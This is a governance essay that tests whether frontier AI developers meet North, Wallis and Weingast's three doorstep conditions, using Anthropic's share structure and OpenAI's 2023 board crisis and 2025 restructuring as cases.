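# Can a frontier AI developer become an accountable institution? North, Wallis and Weingast's doorstep conditions used as a checklist

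## The theory behind the three conditions

The doorstep conditions come from a theory of political and economic development. They are three things that a society ruled by a small elite must have before it can open itself to everyone else. The elite must live under law, its organisations must outlast the people who lead them, and the armed forces must answer to one political authority. *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), by the economist Douglass North, the economic historian John Joseph Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast, gives the fullest statement of the conditions. The book covers whole societies over some ten thousand years, so applying the conditions to a frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time, extends the theory beyond its original subject. Whether the extension holds depends a good deal on what the conditions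 were meant to do.

### Violence and the bargain that contains it

North, Wallis and Weingast think a society can at best contain violence, never eliminate it. They count threats as violence along with physical attacks, and focus mostly on organised groups, from gangs to armies. In a band of twenty-five to fifty people, everyone knows who is dangerous, and repeated dealings give each member a reason to keep the peace. These restraints stop working once a group is too large for its members to know one another. Something else must then restrain strangers, and in their view, whatever a society uses to do this shapes the rest of its institutions.

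Max Weber defined the state as the organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. North, Wallis and Weingast think this definition skips the hard part, which is assembling that monopoly out of many armed people who have no reason to trust one another. They therefore begin a step earlier, on pages 18 and 19 of their book, with two armed leaders who each protect a small group of clients. If one disarms first, the other may kill him, so both stay armed and keep fighting. Suppose instead that they divide the land, labour and trade between them, and each recognises the other's share. People produce more in peace than in war, so each leader collects more than he did while fighting.

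Economists call the extra income a rent. In the book's example, a worker who would take a job for $10 an hour and gets $15 earns a rent of $5. For the two leaders, the alternative is war, so the rent is the extra income that peace brings. Each knows that the other would also lose this rent by fighting, so they can believe each other's promises even though neither gives up his weapons. In *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History*, North, Wallis and Weingast (2006) concede that one leader would do better by killing the other and taking everything if no new rival appeared, but they argue that a new rival always appears.

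Actual bargains have many more parties. Armed leaders need people who can gather and move wealth, such as priests, politicians and traders. These people want a share in return. Together they form the dominant coalition, the powerful people and groups who jointly rule and hold one another in check. Each member gets privileged control of something, perhaps a trade, a court or a church. Because the coalition keeps others out, members earn rents, which here are mostly income above what open competition would allow. The most valuable privilege is the right to form an organisation whose agreements the coalition will enforce. This right makes its holder richer, but it also gives the coalition a hold over him, since the coalition can withdraw its support. North and colleagues call this kind of society a limited access order. They also call it the natural state, because nearly all large societies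 in recorded history have taken this form.

The form is durable, but any particular coalition is fragile. Nobody outside the coalition enforces its bargain, so the bargain lasts only while each member's privileges roughly match that member's power. A climate disaster, a new technology or a hostile neighbour can make one faction stronger, and that faction will ask for more. If the others misjudge its strength, civil war may follow. The coalition also can't admit newcomers freely, because each one takes a share of the rents, and smaller rents give everybody less reason to keep the peace. The opening of a society is therefore puzzling in North, Wallis and Weingast's theory, since letting people in seems likely to bring the fighting back.

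### Personal rule and open access

What people may do in a natural state depends on who they are and whom they know. A duke has privileges that no one else has, and his tenant is protected because of his tie to the duke. An impersonal rule treats everyone in a category alike. Such rules are hard to achieve. On page 11, North, Wallis and Weingast claim that natural states cannot issue even a driving licence impersonally, citing research on corruption in India.

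The difficulty is greatest at the top, where the person is hard to separate from the office. It was unclear whether a king's powers belonged to him or to the office he held. Medieval Europe dealt with this by giving the king two bodies, his own mortal one and the undying body of the office. North, Wallis and Weingast extend the question well beyond kings (pp. 34–35), arguing that relations are still personal wherever the right to use an organisation belongs to its leader as an individual rather than to the organisation itself.

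In an open access order, anyone who meets general requirements may form organisations and compete in politics and markets. Britain opened incorporation in this way in 1844, when any group could form a company by filing the right forms. People still seek rents, and inventors still earn them, but newcomers soon compete them away. The state holds Weber's monopoly of force, but a governing party that abuses it risks losing office, because the party needs the support of economic and social interests that it does not control. Open politics and open markets therefore support each other.

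A society can have an open access order without extending the rights of citizens to everyone. In *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*, North, Wallis and colleagues (2007) suggest roughly that a society where 5 percent of the population enjoys these rights probably has limited access, while a third or more can be enough to sustain open access.

*Violence and Social Orders* (2009, p. xii) estimates that perhaps 25 countries, with 15 percent of the world's population, had open access, and that the other 175 or so were natural states. It supports this contrast with figures on organisations and growth. Countries with incomes above $20,000 a head had an average of 1,106 formal trade and business organisations each, while the poorest countries had 30. Between 1950 and 2004, the rich countries, excluding four oil producers, grew by 3.88 percent in their good years, compared with 5.35 percent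 for countries below $20,000. But they had good years 84 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent, and in bad years their incomes fell by about half as much. North and colleagues take this as a sign that open societies cope better with shocks. However, the figures group countries by income rather than access, so they are consistent with the theory but don't test it.

### The three conditions

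A natural state reaches the doorstep when its elites can deal with one another impersonally. Page 151 of the book lists what this takes.

Rule of law for elites means that members of the elite can take their disputes to courts or officials who apply the rules impartially and whose decisions bind them. The rules can give a lord and a lesser landowner different rights, as long as everyone of the same standing gets the same treatment. North, Wallis and Weingast distinguish this sharply from the rule of law in a modern open society, which covers everybody (p. 154).

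A perpetually lived organisation is one whose identity and promises do not depend on who its members or leaders are. A corporation normally qualifies, but a partnership that has to re-form whenever a partner dies does not. An organisation that a ruler can dissolve at will does not qualify either, however old it is. The state must also be perpetually lived, because a ruler whose promises lapse when he dies cannot guarantee anyone else's promises after his death.

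Consolidated control of the military means that one organisation, normally part of the government, commands all the country's armed forces, and that credible conventions determine when that organisation may use force against citizens and members of the coalition. When control of arms is divided among several groups, every merchant and bishop needs an armed patron, and agreements between the clients of different patrons are worth little once fighting starts. A faction that seizes all the weapons does not meet the condition. North, Wallis and Weingast call that a tyranny, and they doubt it would last, because the unarmed factions would have no reason to believe its promises.

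The wording of this last condition has changed. In 2006 North and colleagues called it "political control of the military", which they described in a note as very close to civilian control of a professional army. The book calls it "consolidated political control" on page 26 and "consolidated control" on page 151. The substance changed less than the name, since the 2006 text already required a single organisation in command. Still, the two adjectives on page 26 cover different faults. Political control is missing when an army has one chain of command but the wrong person at the top, and consolidated control is missing when half the regiments ignore a lawful civilian minister.

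North, Wallis and Weingast also became less sure that the conditions must develop in a particular order. In 2006 they held that lasting organisations require the rule of law for elites, and that control of the military requires both. By 2009 they said only that the conditions had built on one another in the first countries to move to open access, and that it was unclear whether the order was necessary.

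### From privilege to right

In a 2006 book on the origins of democracy, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites concede power when they fear revolution and expect to lose less by giving way. North and colleagues object that this treats the elite as if it were one person. They see it as a set of rival factions, each with more to fear from the others than from people outside the elite.

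North, Wallis and Weingast describe two steps. First, members of the elite turn their privileges, which are personal and can be revoked by the coalition, into rights that all of them hold in the same form. These rights are safer than privileges because every member has a stake in defending them. In the second step, which North and his coauthors call the transition proper, the elite secures those rights in formal institutions and extends them to more of the population. The courts and legal forms already exist by then, so covering more people is fairly easy.

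Company shares show how equal protection within the elite can lead to protection for people outside it. A tradable share is worth more if its next owner will get the same protection regardless of rank, so elite shareholders had a reason to want equal protection among themselves. North and colleagues argue that these shareholders could then gain by extending it to the few buyers outside the elite who had money to invest. By the late 1700s, three countries had probably met the doorstep conditions: Britain, France and the United States. Britain and the United States made the transition to open access between 1800 and 1850, and France had done so by 1880.

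On page 150 of the book, North and colleagues set three logical requirements for any explanation of such a change:

1. The institutions, organisations and behaviour in place at the start must be consistent with the logic of a natural state.
2. Each change along the way must suit the interests of members of the dominant coalition, although its results may be unintended.
3. The change must happen in historical time, through steps that reinforce one another, and the existing political and economic systems must be able to sustain each increase in access.

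These requirements exclude any explanation in which the elite simply has a change of heart. They also exclude one in which it sets out to build a modern democracy, because nobody in the eighteenth century had seen an open access society or knew how to make one. The 2006 paper by North and colleagues uses banking in Massachusetts to show how access can open without anyone acting against the interests of the people in charge. American states at that time restricted entry into banking, and Massachusetts owned shares in the banks it protected. In the 1810s it began to tax bank capital to keep new banks out, but the tax brought in more than the dividends did. The state sold its shares and let new banks open. By the early 1830s it drew more than half its revenue from the tax and had more banks than any other state.

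### Limits the authors set

North and colleagues say a society meeting the doorstep conditions can open further but will not inevitably do so (pages 26 and 151), and they call the conditions necessary but not sufficient (page 189). A society may stay on the doorstep or slip back from it. In their view, classical Athens, republican Rome and the city-states of Renaissance Italy seem to have reached the doorstep, but none became an open access society.

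North, Wallis and Weingast describe their book in its preface as a conceptual framework, not a formal model that yields explicit tests. On page 263 they add that their historical cases illustrate the framework, and that they attempted no statistical analysis because no straightforward measures of their concepts exist. They also expect specialists to accuse them of lifting examples out of context, and they admit to doing so ("and we have"). A checklist built on this theory can organise an assessor's questions, but it cannot come with a pass mark that past cases have validated.

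North, Wallis and Weingast warn that the same institution can work quite differently in different surroundings. In the nineteenth century, Latin American countries adopted constitutions much like that of the United States, but did not become open as a result. In many weaker natural states, a corporation with a proper charter still needs the government's goodwill to survive. A constitution or charter alone is therefore weak evidence that a condition is met, and an assessor using the checklist also has to find out who can override it.

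### Accountability as a separate goal

In this report, an accountable institution is an organisation that must answer to people outside its leadership, who can penalise it under rules its leaders cannot rewrite alone. This definition does not come from North and colleagues, and it requires more than openness or good intentions. A company that publishes candid reports about itself is not accountable if nobody can act on them. A company whose outside overseers can fine it or remove its chief executive is also not accountable if the chief executive can change their powers at will.

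Open access is a different goal from accountability because it describes a whole society, particularly who may form organisations and compete. A single company therefore cannot be an open access order, but it can be accountable without letting everyone share in running it. A society can also have open access while some of its companies answer to almost no one but their owners.

The doorstep conditions protect members of an elite from one another, which does not amount to accountability. If the founders and large investors of an AI developer could enforce their agreements against each other in court, the company's commitments survived a change of leader, and one legitimate authority controlled its most dangerous models, power inside the company would be less personal. People outside it would still need a way to penalise it. In the original theory, outsiders gain rights only in the second step,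 which many societies on the doorstep may never take.

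## Deciding what to test, and how founders differ from a ruling elite

The doorstep conditions describe whole societies, so an assessor who applies them to a frontier AI developer must first decide what counts as the society, because that choice changes what each condition means. The developer could be a small polity, with founders, owners and a few others as its elite. It could be one organisation among many inside a state. Or it could be a member of a national coalition, alongside senior officials, military leaders, chip makers and rival developers.

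| | Small polity | Organisation inside a state | Member of a national coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the elite are | People who can block the company's major decisions | The country's elite, which may or may not include the company's owners | Senior officials, military leaders, developers and their main suppliers |
| Rule of law for elites | Insiders take disputes to a judge whom none of them controls, and those of the same standing get the same treatment | Courts apply the same law to this company as to any other | Officials and developers deal with each other under general rules, and courts can bind both |
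| Perpetually lived organisations | The company's promises bind its next chief executive | The company outlives its owners, and the government cannot dissolve it at will | Agreements between government and developers survive elections and changes of chief executive |
| Control of the military | One legitimate authority controls the most dangerous models, under known rules | The state alone commands armed force | Lawful civilian leaders command the armed forces and any AI models these use |

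Nobody seems to have published work that applies the three conditions to AI developers. The political scientist Andrew Hall comes closest in a 2026 essay that draws on an earlier paper by North and Weingast about England.

Whether an assessor treats the company as an organisation or as a polity can reverse a result. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. As an organisation, the company has perpetual life because it is a corporation and will outlive its owners. As a polity, it may fail that condition because the next chief executive can drop the promise. Both answers are correct, but an assessor who records only the pass leaves out the answer that matters to people outside the company.

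The polity reading suits most questions about the company itself, such as who can overrule a founder, which promises still hold after a change of leader, and who can use the most dangerous models. The organisation reading works better as a preliminary check, because if courts do not bind the company, its charter and contracts protect nobody and there is little point in studying them. Passing this check reveals little about a company, though, since every other company under the same courts passes too.

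The coalition reading stays closest to the original theory. North and colleagues call the state an organisation of organisations (p. 31), and a powerful developer could be one of its member organisations. But this reading mostly tests the country. Two developers in the same country would get similar marks even if one had a founder who answered to nobody. An assessor should keep it for a developer's dealings with government, where the other readings can miss a lot. According to Peers, in *Trump's Burdensome AI Regulation; Apple's Price Hike*, the US government was to approve each customer's access to a new OpenAI model, a power that nobody could discover from OpenAI's charter.

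### Who belongs to the developer's elite

In a note to their 2006 paper, North and colleagues define elites simply as the people who share power in the dominant coalition. For a developer, a workable test is whether someone could stop or change a major decision by refusing to cooperate. Six groups are likely to include such people:

- Founders can withhold their leadership and their reputation. A founder whom the staff trust can threaten to take people with him even if he has no votes left.
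- Controlling shareholders can withhold the votes that the company needs to elect directors, sell itself or rewrite its charter.
- Directors can refuse to approve major decisions, and a majority of them can usually dismiss the chief executive.
- Large investors can refuse to put in more money. Some also have contracts under which the company needs their consent for certain acts.
- Cloud and chip suppliers can withhold the computing capacity that a developer needs to train and run its models.
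- Researchers who are hard to replace can withhold their labour and their knowledge of how to train models. The threat is greater if they would leave together.

One person can belong to several of these groups. Dario Amodei is a co-founder, the chief executive and a director of the AI developer Anthropic. Natural states also combined roles. North and colleagues mention kings in ancient China who were at once military leader, political leader and chief shaman (p. 20). An assessor should therefore count people as well as offices, because one person may hold three offices that appear to check one another.

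Votes are only a rough guide to membership. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, so its trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, also belong on the list. Employees vote on a few matters. Strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes, but a partner that also supplied computing capacity would still have considerable power.

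Suppliers count because the sums involved are so large. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A supplier under contract cannot lawfully cut off a customer that pays on time, so its leverage is greatest when the developer wants more capacity or has trouble paying. The supplier also depends on the developer for future income. Each side can hurt the other but would lose by doing so, much like the two armed leaders in North, Wallis and Weingast's example.

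Researchers may lose leverage if AI systems take over more of the work of building AI systems. A developer would then lose less when a group of researchers resigned, and its leaders would have less reason to listen to them. An assessor should therefore update the list of insiders regularly.

Junior employees, small shareholders, users and the general public are mostly outside the elite. A user who can get a complaint heard only by knowing someone at the company depends on a personal tie, as a duke's tenant does in a natural state. Government officials are outsiders under the polity reading but members of the elite under the coalition reading.

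### How founders differ from a ruling elite

The largest difference is that the company is subject to the courts. North and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of organisation (p. 16). In an adherent organisation, no outside party enforces the members' agreements, so an agreement lasts only as long as every member gains by keeping it. In a contractual organisation, an outside party does enforce agreements, so members can also make ones they may later want to break. A dominant coalition has to be adherent, whereas an AI developer is largely contractual. Its charter comes from a state (Delaware, in Anthropic's case), and an investor who thinks the founders have broken the charter can go to an independent judge.

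This makes rule of law for elites much easier to meet, as well as perpetual life, which a corporation normally has. But courts can enforce only obligations that the law recognises, which include a founder's contracts but may not include a safety pledge on a website. They will also uphold a charter that lets one founder decide almost everything. And North and colleagues, following the economist Oliver Williamson, accept that much of what happens inside a firm rests on agreements that members keep only because it suits them. An assessor can sort a developer's promises by who could enforce each one in court, since a promise that nobody can enforce is no safer than a bargain between two warlords.

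Members of a company's elite can also leave. A researcher who loses an argument can join a rival, and an investor can sell. North and colleagues write that in the weakest natural states, people risk death when they make political mistakes (p. 42). A discontented faction there may walk out of a coalition and perhaps return to fight (p. 50), but leaving a company is far less dangerous. Being able to leave easily lowers the stakes of a dispute, so insiders find it easier to accept an impartial ruling, but it also makes their acceptance harder to verify. If the losers of every dispute resign quietly, no judge has to rule against a founder, and nobody learns whether the founder would obey.

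The perpetual life condition is harder to meet when people can leave easily, because a developer can lose the people behind its plans within days. But each time a senior person leaves, an assessor can check whether the commitments that person made are still in force.

Shareholders who sell their shares put less pressure on founders when the buyers cannot gain control of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one to buyers. Unhappy shareholders can sell, and the price may fall, but no buyer can collect enough of those shares to outvote the founders.

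Taken literally, North, Wallis and Weingast's condition on military control is meaningless inside a company. Nobody in a developer's elite has an army, and in an open access order the state has already consolidated control of the armed forces. An assessor can keep the condition only by replacing the army with something else. The most dangerous models are the obvious substitute, because whoever controls them may be able to do serious harm. The law firm Paul Weiss, for instance, links Anthropic's work with the federal government on its Claude Mythos model to the risk that attackers could turn the model against US infrastructure.

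The substitute leaves out part of the original reasoning. A merchant in a natural state needs an armed patron, but an investor in an AI developer does not need a protector with access to a model. Models are also easier to steal than armies because a thief can copy one without removing the original, which makes sole control harder to achieve.

Punishing abuse may be easier, however. In 2006 North and colleagues argued that the unarmed members of a coalition will accept a unified army only if everyone agrees on what counts as a legitimate use of force and the unarmed groups can discipline whoever abuses it, for example through economic sanctions (pp. 60–61). A developer's elite has sanctions available, since directors can dismiss executives, investors can refuse money and suppliers can refuse new orders, but it may lack the agreement on legitimate use. The coalition reading doesn't require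 this substitution because it involves real armies.

The absence of arms also removes the theory's main justification for rents, which is that they keep dangerous people peaceful. In a company, high pay and valuable shares give talented people a reason to stay. If these shrink, people resign rather than fight. North, Wallis and Weingast's theory therefore does not support a founder who argues that sharing power would bring chaos.

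Natural states are run by rivals. According to North and colleagues, a king is never more powerful than the coalition of his peers (p. 31), and the members of that coalition want rules largely to protect themselves from one another. A founder who holds most of the votes has much less to fear from his peers, so he has less reason to accept rules that bind him. This makes two conditions harder to meet, rule of law for elites and perpetual life for organizations. North and colleagues noted the problem in 2006, when they wrote that no single member of a corporation can dissolve it at will, except for "a single individual with majority control" (p. 54). The book gives nearly the same definition on page 152 but omits this exception, which should be restored when applying the definition to AI developers.

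A founder with a voting majority doesn't have complete power, since researchers can still resign and suppliers can still decline new orders. But courts will enforce that majority even if other people have come to matter far more to the company's success. In a natural state, a faction that had gained power in this way might fight for a larger share. Court enforcement prevents such fights, but it also removes much of the pressure for reform.

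Some rivalry returns when several founders share the majority, as the seven at Anthropic do. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. An assessor should ask how the seven settle disagreements, because a founder who can always win over the other six is close to being a majority owner.

Companies also change much faster than countries. North and colleagues say the events leading up to the first transitions to open access took centuries (p. 27), while a developer can rewrite its charter in months. Under Anthropic's filing, the founders were to receive their controlling share immediately before the public offering closed. Speed makes the formal part of each condition easier to adopt but the substance harder to prove. North and colleagues argue that people come to believe an organisation will keep its promises only through a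 long, gradual process (p. 159), and a company that is a few years old has had little time for one.

Rome shows what early evidence can look like. After two nobles, Brutus and Collatinus, drove out the last king, the Senate elected them as the first consuls, on the understanding that it would choose two new ones every year. North and colleagues say the two men validated the new office by stepping down when their year ended (p. 44). Until then, the term limit had been only a promise. The arrangement eventually failed when consuls led armies the Senate could not resist. For a developer, the comparable moment is the first time a founder loses a vote or lawsuit he cares about and complies. If this has not happened, the assessor should record the condition as untested rather than met.

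### Whether the comparison holds

The case for treating a developer as a polity is that a few people hold power, large rents are at stake, and privileges belong to named persons. Showing that a few people hold power is easy but proves little by itself, because small groups run many companies that nobody would call polities.

A natural state is held together by rents, meaning income from keeping others out. Investors had put $141 billion into Anthropic by October 2026, by Mowshowitz's count, and they presumably expect a large return, but that return could come from innovation instead. Mowshowitz reports quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, and thinks Anthropic struggled that quarter against OpenAI and others. That looks more like competition than a royal monopoly, although some rents may go to staff as pay and so never appear as profit.

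Very few newcomers could match computing commitments of $800 billion, which limits entry. But a high cost of entry is not a privilege, because no official has to refuse anyone. The comparison with a ruling elite would be much stronger if a developer got exclusive rights to scarce chips, or a licence that the government denied to others. An assessor should look for such arrangements before calling a developer's income a rent in the sense used here.

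Personal privilege is the most convincing part of the case. Anyone with enough money can buy Anthropic's public shares, but the founders' company starts with seven named members, and nobody can join it by buying shares on the market. Access to models can be personal too. Paul Weiss says Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to a selected group of 20 organisations and later to 150. If an outside bank could not get the model by meeting published criteria, access was a privilege, as membership of England's Russia Company was in the sixteenth century. Anthropic had a security reason for limiting access, which can justify keeping the group small, but choosing its members by hand is still not an impersonal rule.

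North and colleagues give the polity reading some support. Roman lawyers never settled whether a city had to answer for its mayor's decisions, or the mayor for decisions he made on the city's behalf. In a note on this problem (p. 160), North and colleagues cite Enron and WorldCom, two American companies that collapsed after accounting frauds, as signs that open societies still have trouble separating a corporation from the individuals who act for it. They evidently did not think a modern charter had solved the problem.

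A critic can answer that a company in an open access order already meets all the conditions. Courts hold its owners to the law, its charter gives it perpetual life, and the state controls the army. Every developer with a similar charter would pass, so the checklist would not distinguish them.

The critic is right about the organisation reading, so that reading can serve only as a preliminary check. The objection fails against the polity reading, because the law leaves many of the answers to whoever writes the charter. Two Delaware companies can have the same legal form, yet the founder of the first can cancel any safety commitment alone, while the founder of the second needs the consent of a board he cannot dismiss. Both companies legally have perpetual life, but a commitment has a good chance of outlasting the founder's support for it only in the second.

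The critic has a better argument against using the theory to predict how a developer will change. North, Wallis and Weingast explain how rivals with no judge above them come to accept one, but the founders of an AI developer had a judge above them from the day they signed the charter. The theory also holds that elites who have secured rights for themselves then find it profitable to extend those rights to others. This doesn't apply to founders either, because they can attract investors, staff and customers without giving them a say in how the company uses its models. An assessor can therefore use the three conditions as questions about who holds power in a developer, but the theory gives no reason to expect that a developer that meets them will extend rights to others.

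## Testing the first condition on founders and owners

Of the conditions, rule of law for elites bears most directly on founders and owners, because a developer meets it only if they can lose a dispute and have to accept the result. It requires binding, unbiased decisions and the same treatment for everyone of the same standing. North and colleagues call a decision unbiased if judges apply the laws fairly, even if the laws themselves are unfair (p. 151). Under the law of the Salic Franks, killing a lord carried a much heavier penalty than killing a slave, but a court that imposed the heavier penalty on everyone who killed a lord would still have been unbiased. Similarly, a company can give its founders ten votes a share and its investors one and still meet the condition, provided each of them gets what the rules promise.

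Rule of law is also a matter of degree. Legal systems vary along four dimensions (p. 155):

1. The activities that the law covers, such as land, crime or contracts.
2. The people it covers. In medieval England, only freeholders could take a land dispute to the king's courts.
3. The categories of person it recognises, which can range from one category for everybody to a separate one for each individual.
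4. The amount of bias in how officials enforce the law and judges decide cases.

### English land and the strength of identical rights

English land law changed along these dimensions over more than five centuries. In his coronation oath of 1100, Henry I promised that when a tenant died, the heirs could take over the land after paying a fair fee. All freeholders shared this right of inheritance, but the law still sorted elite landowners into several types. Powerful lords also had an advantage in court, so a man's hold on his land depended partly on how powerful he was. The types gradually merged until the law recognised one kind of elite landowner, the freeholder, and one way of holding land. North and colleagues think England finally had rule of law for elite land when Parliament passed the Tenures Abolition Act in 1660. Even then, rule of law covered only one activity, landholding, and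 excluded the copyholders, who held land without the freeholders' political rights.

Merging the categories mattered because identical rights are easier to defend than individual privileges. Suppose a king takes back land that a duke holds under a grant made only to him. The other dukes lose nothing, and one of them may hope to get the land. If the king instead denies a freeholder's heir his inheritance, he sets a precedent that threatens every other freeholder. People also agree more easily on what a right includes when they all hold it. North and colleagues argue that English landowners therefore had a common interest in protecting their rights against the king or a faction of their own.

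Investors in a company are in a similar position. If a hundred of them hold the same right to vote on a sale and the founder ignores one investor's right, the other ninety-nine have a reason to object. If each investor had negotiated a separate right in private, the others might never learn of the breach. But the argument is weaker for a company than for a kingdom, because an investor can often sell his shares instead of helping to defend the right.

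### Four questions and the documents that answer them

An assessor can turn these criteria into four questions about a developer.

| Question | Documents to read | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Does a body that the leader cannot remove decide disputes among founders, directors and investors? | Charter and bylaws on appointing and removing directors; clauses in shareholder agreements on where disputes go; court records | A board that the leader cannot dismiss but his supporters can drive out |
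| 1b. Do holders of the same class of right get the same treatment? | Share terms in the charter; shareholder agreements; private side agreements and commercial contracts with investors | Equal terms within a class that has only one member |
| 1c. Does changing a rule need the consent of someone it does not bind? | Amendment clauses in the charter and bylaws; agreements with regulators; membership lists of each board | Consent from a separate body made up of the same people |
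| 1d. Has a rule gone against the most powerful person and held? | Court judgments, and records of what the company did afterwards; votes and resignations | A case that the leader won, or a loss he did not mind |

Questions 1a and 1b follow the criteria closely. Question 1c draws on what North and colleagues write about Roman emperors, whom the law could not bind because they could change it. Question 1d is included because a rule that has only ever suited the leader is no evidence that it would restrain him.

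The checklist has no separate question about which activities and people a rule covers, but this coverage limits every answer. For example, a court may be able to hear a shareholder's complaint about a lost vote but not a researcher's complaint about a cancelled safety test. Anyone answering yes to question 1a should therefore state which disputes the deciding body can hear and who can bring them.

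OpenAI is a good company to try the questions on because its founders have fought one another in the boardroom and in court.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a for-profit business that the nonprofit controlled. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Two of them, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, were co-founders who also ran the company. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) traces the five days in which the board dismissed Altman and then took him back.

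On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman, who had not been at the meeting, lost the chairmanship and resigned as president the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Press reports said that by the next day, pressure from investors and employees had led the directors to want both men back. But on 19 November they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

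Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced on 20 November that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab at the company. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two men and then resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. On 22 November Altman returned as chief executive under a new three-person board, whose only member from the old board was Adam D'Angelo. Altman did not get a seat at first but later rejoined the board.

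Before that week, OpenAI would have done well on question 1a, since Altman was one of six directors and could not remove the others. But the board was badly placed to judge this dispute because it was a party to it, having complained that Altman had not been candid with the board. Its decision also didn't bind anyone for long, and most of the directors lost their seats after the dispute.

The settlement was also personal rather than impersonal. Employees demanded the return of two particular men and named two people they wanted as directors. One of these, Bret Taylor, became chair.

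### Did the rule fail, or did the board misjudge its support?

On one reading of these events, the rule failed. The board had the right to dismiss the chief executive and used it, but staff and investors overrode the decision. Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat to resign believable, since they had much less to lose by leaving. If this reading is right, more skilful directors would probably have lost too.

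On the other reading, the board misjudged a coalition whose support it needed. According to Brockman, Murati was the only senior manager who knew of the dismissal in advance. The directors trusted her enough to put her in charge, but three days later she signed the letter against them, which attacked their competence as well as their decision. If the directors had first won over a few senior managers and investors, or explained the decision more fully in public, fewer people might have signed, and Altman might have stayed out.

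North and colleagues help to weigh the two readings when they write that formal laws at odds with the distribution of interests within the coalition do not stay in force for long, even if they stay on the books (p. 155). At OpenAI, the right to dismiss the chief executive belonged to directors who controlled neither the labour nor most of the money that the company needed. The right stayed on the books after Altman came back, but any director who considered using it again now knew that the dismissal might be reversed.

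The remark is about societies with no outside judge, whereas OpenAI's directors could have asked a court to uphold the dismissal. A ruling would not have helped them much, because a court can't make 670 other people stay in their jobs. The remark therefore applies to a company whenever the coalition's main threat is to leave.

The second reading explains why the board lost so quickly, but it does not show that the rule worked. If directors can dismiss the leader only when staff and investors agree, then staff and investors make the decision and the directors announce it. On both readings, the answer to question 1a is that the board's decision was not binding.

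The remedy depends on which reading is right. If the directors were merely careless, better directors and better preparation would be enough. If the rule did not match who actually held power, a developer would have to make mass resignation less attractive, or give its board allies whom no rival company can hire. The evidence favours the latter reading, because an offer of jobs for the entire staff would have threatened even a well-prepared board. Still, the board prepared so badly that nobody can know how a better attempt would have gone.

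Using the remark risks hindsight bias, because anyone can decide that a rule was at odds with power after it fails, or well matched to power after it lasts. An assessor can guard against this by writing down, before any dispute starts, what each group could withhold and where its members could go. In OpenAI's case, such a list would have shown that a large investor had the means to hire most of the staff.

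### Equal treatment among investors

Question 1b allows investors to have different rights, as long as everyone who holds the same kind of share gets the same deal. Fan and Nguyen write that venture capital firms usually receive preferred shares, which often carry board seats, a power to block certain decisions, and a right to be paid before other shareholders. Early investors may get better terms than later ones. If the company then does badly, new investors may insist that the earlier ones exchange their preferred shares for ordinary ones or accept a new board. The company would fail question 1b if a private side agreement spared one favoured investor from these changes.

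Two of the most important sets of rights at OpenAI each belong to a single holder. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds all the Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint the company's directors. Class N holders are all treated the same only because the foundation is the sole holder. Microsoft's rights come from a contract. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft can use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work), whichever comes first. Another investor could not get this right by buying the same number of shares.

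This resembles the way Charlemagne granted rights to abbeys, as North and colleagues describe it. He made a separate grant to each abbey, so privileges differed from one abbot to the next. Such arrangements can be reasonable. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and the nonprofit needs special shares to control a company in which it owns a minority stake.

Other parties have little reason to defend a right that only one party holds, so the holder has to bargain alone whenever the terms come up for change. In the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier and lost its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. No other shareholder's rights depended on the outcome. An assessor answering question 1b therefore also has to read OpenAI's contracts with major investors,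 because its share terms alone would give too favourable a picture.

### Who had to agree to the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, would run the business, and the nonprofit would turn to charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

Two state attorneys general had the power to object to OpenAI's recapitalization plan. OpenAI's nonprofit is chartered in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed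 it to. In October 2025, more than a year after starting her review, Jennings agreed not to object to a version that kept the nonprofit in control.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, contains several terms that bear on question 1c:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors.
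- The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Disputes under the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

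The clearest reason to answer yes to question 1c is that both sides must agree to end the memorandum, so OpenAI cannot cancel its promises to California without the consent of an official outside the company. Those promises do not restrict what that official may do.

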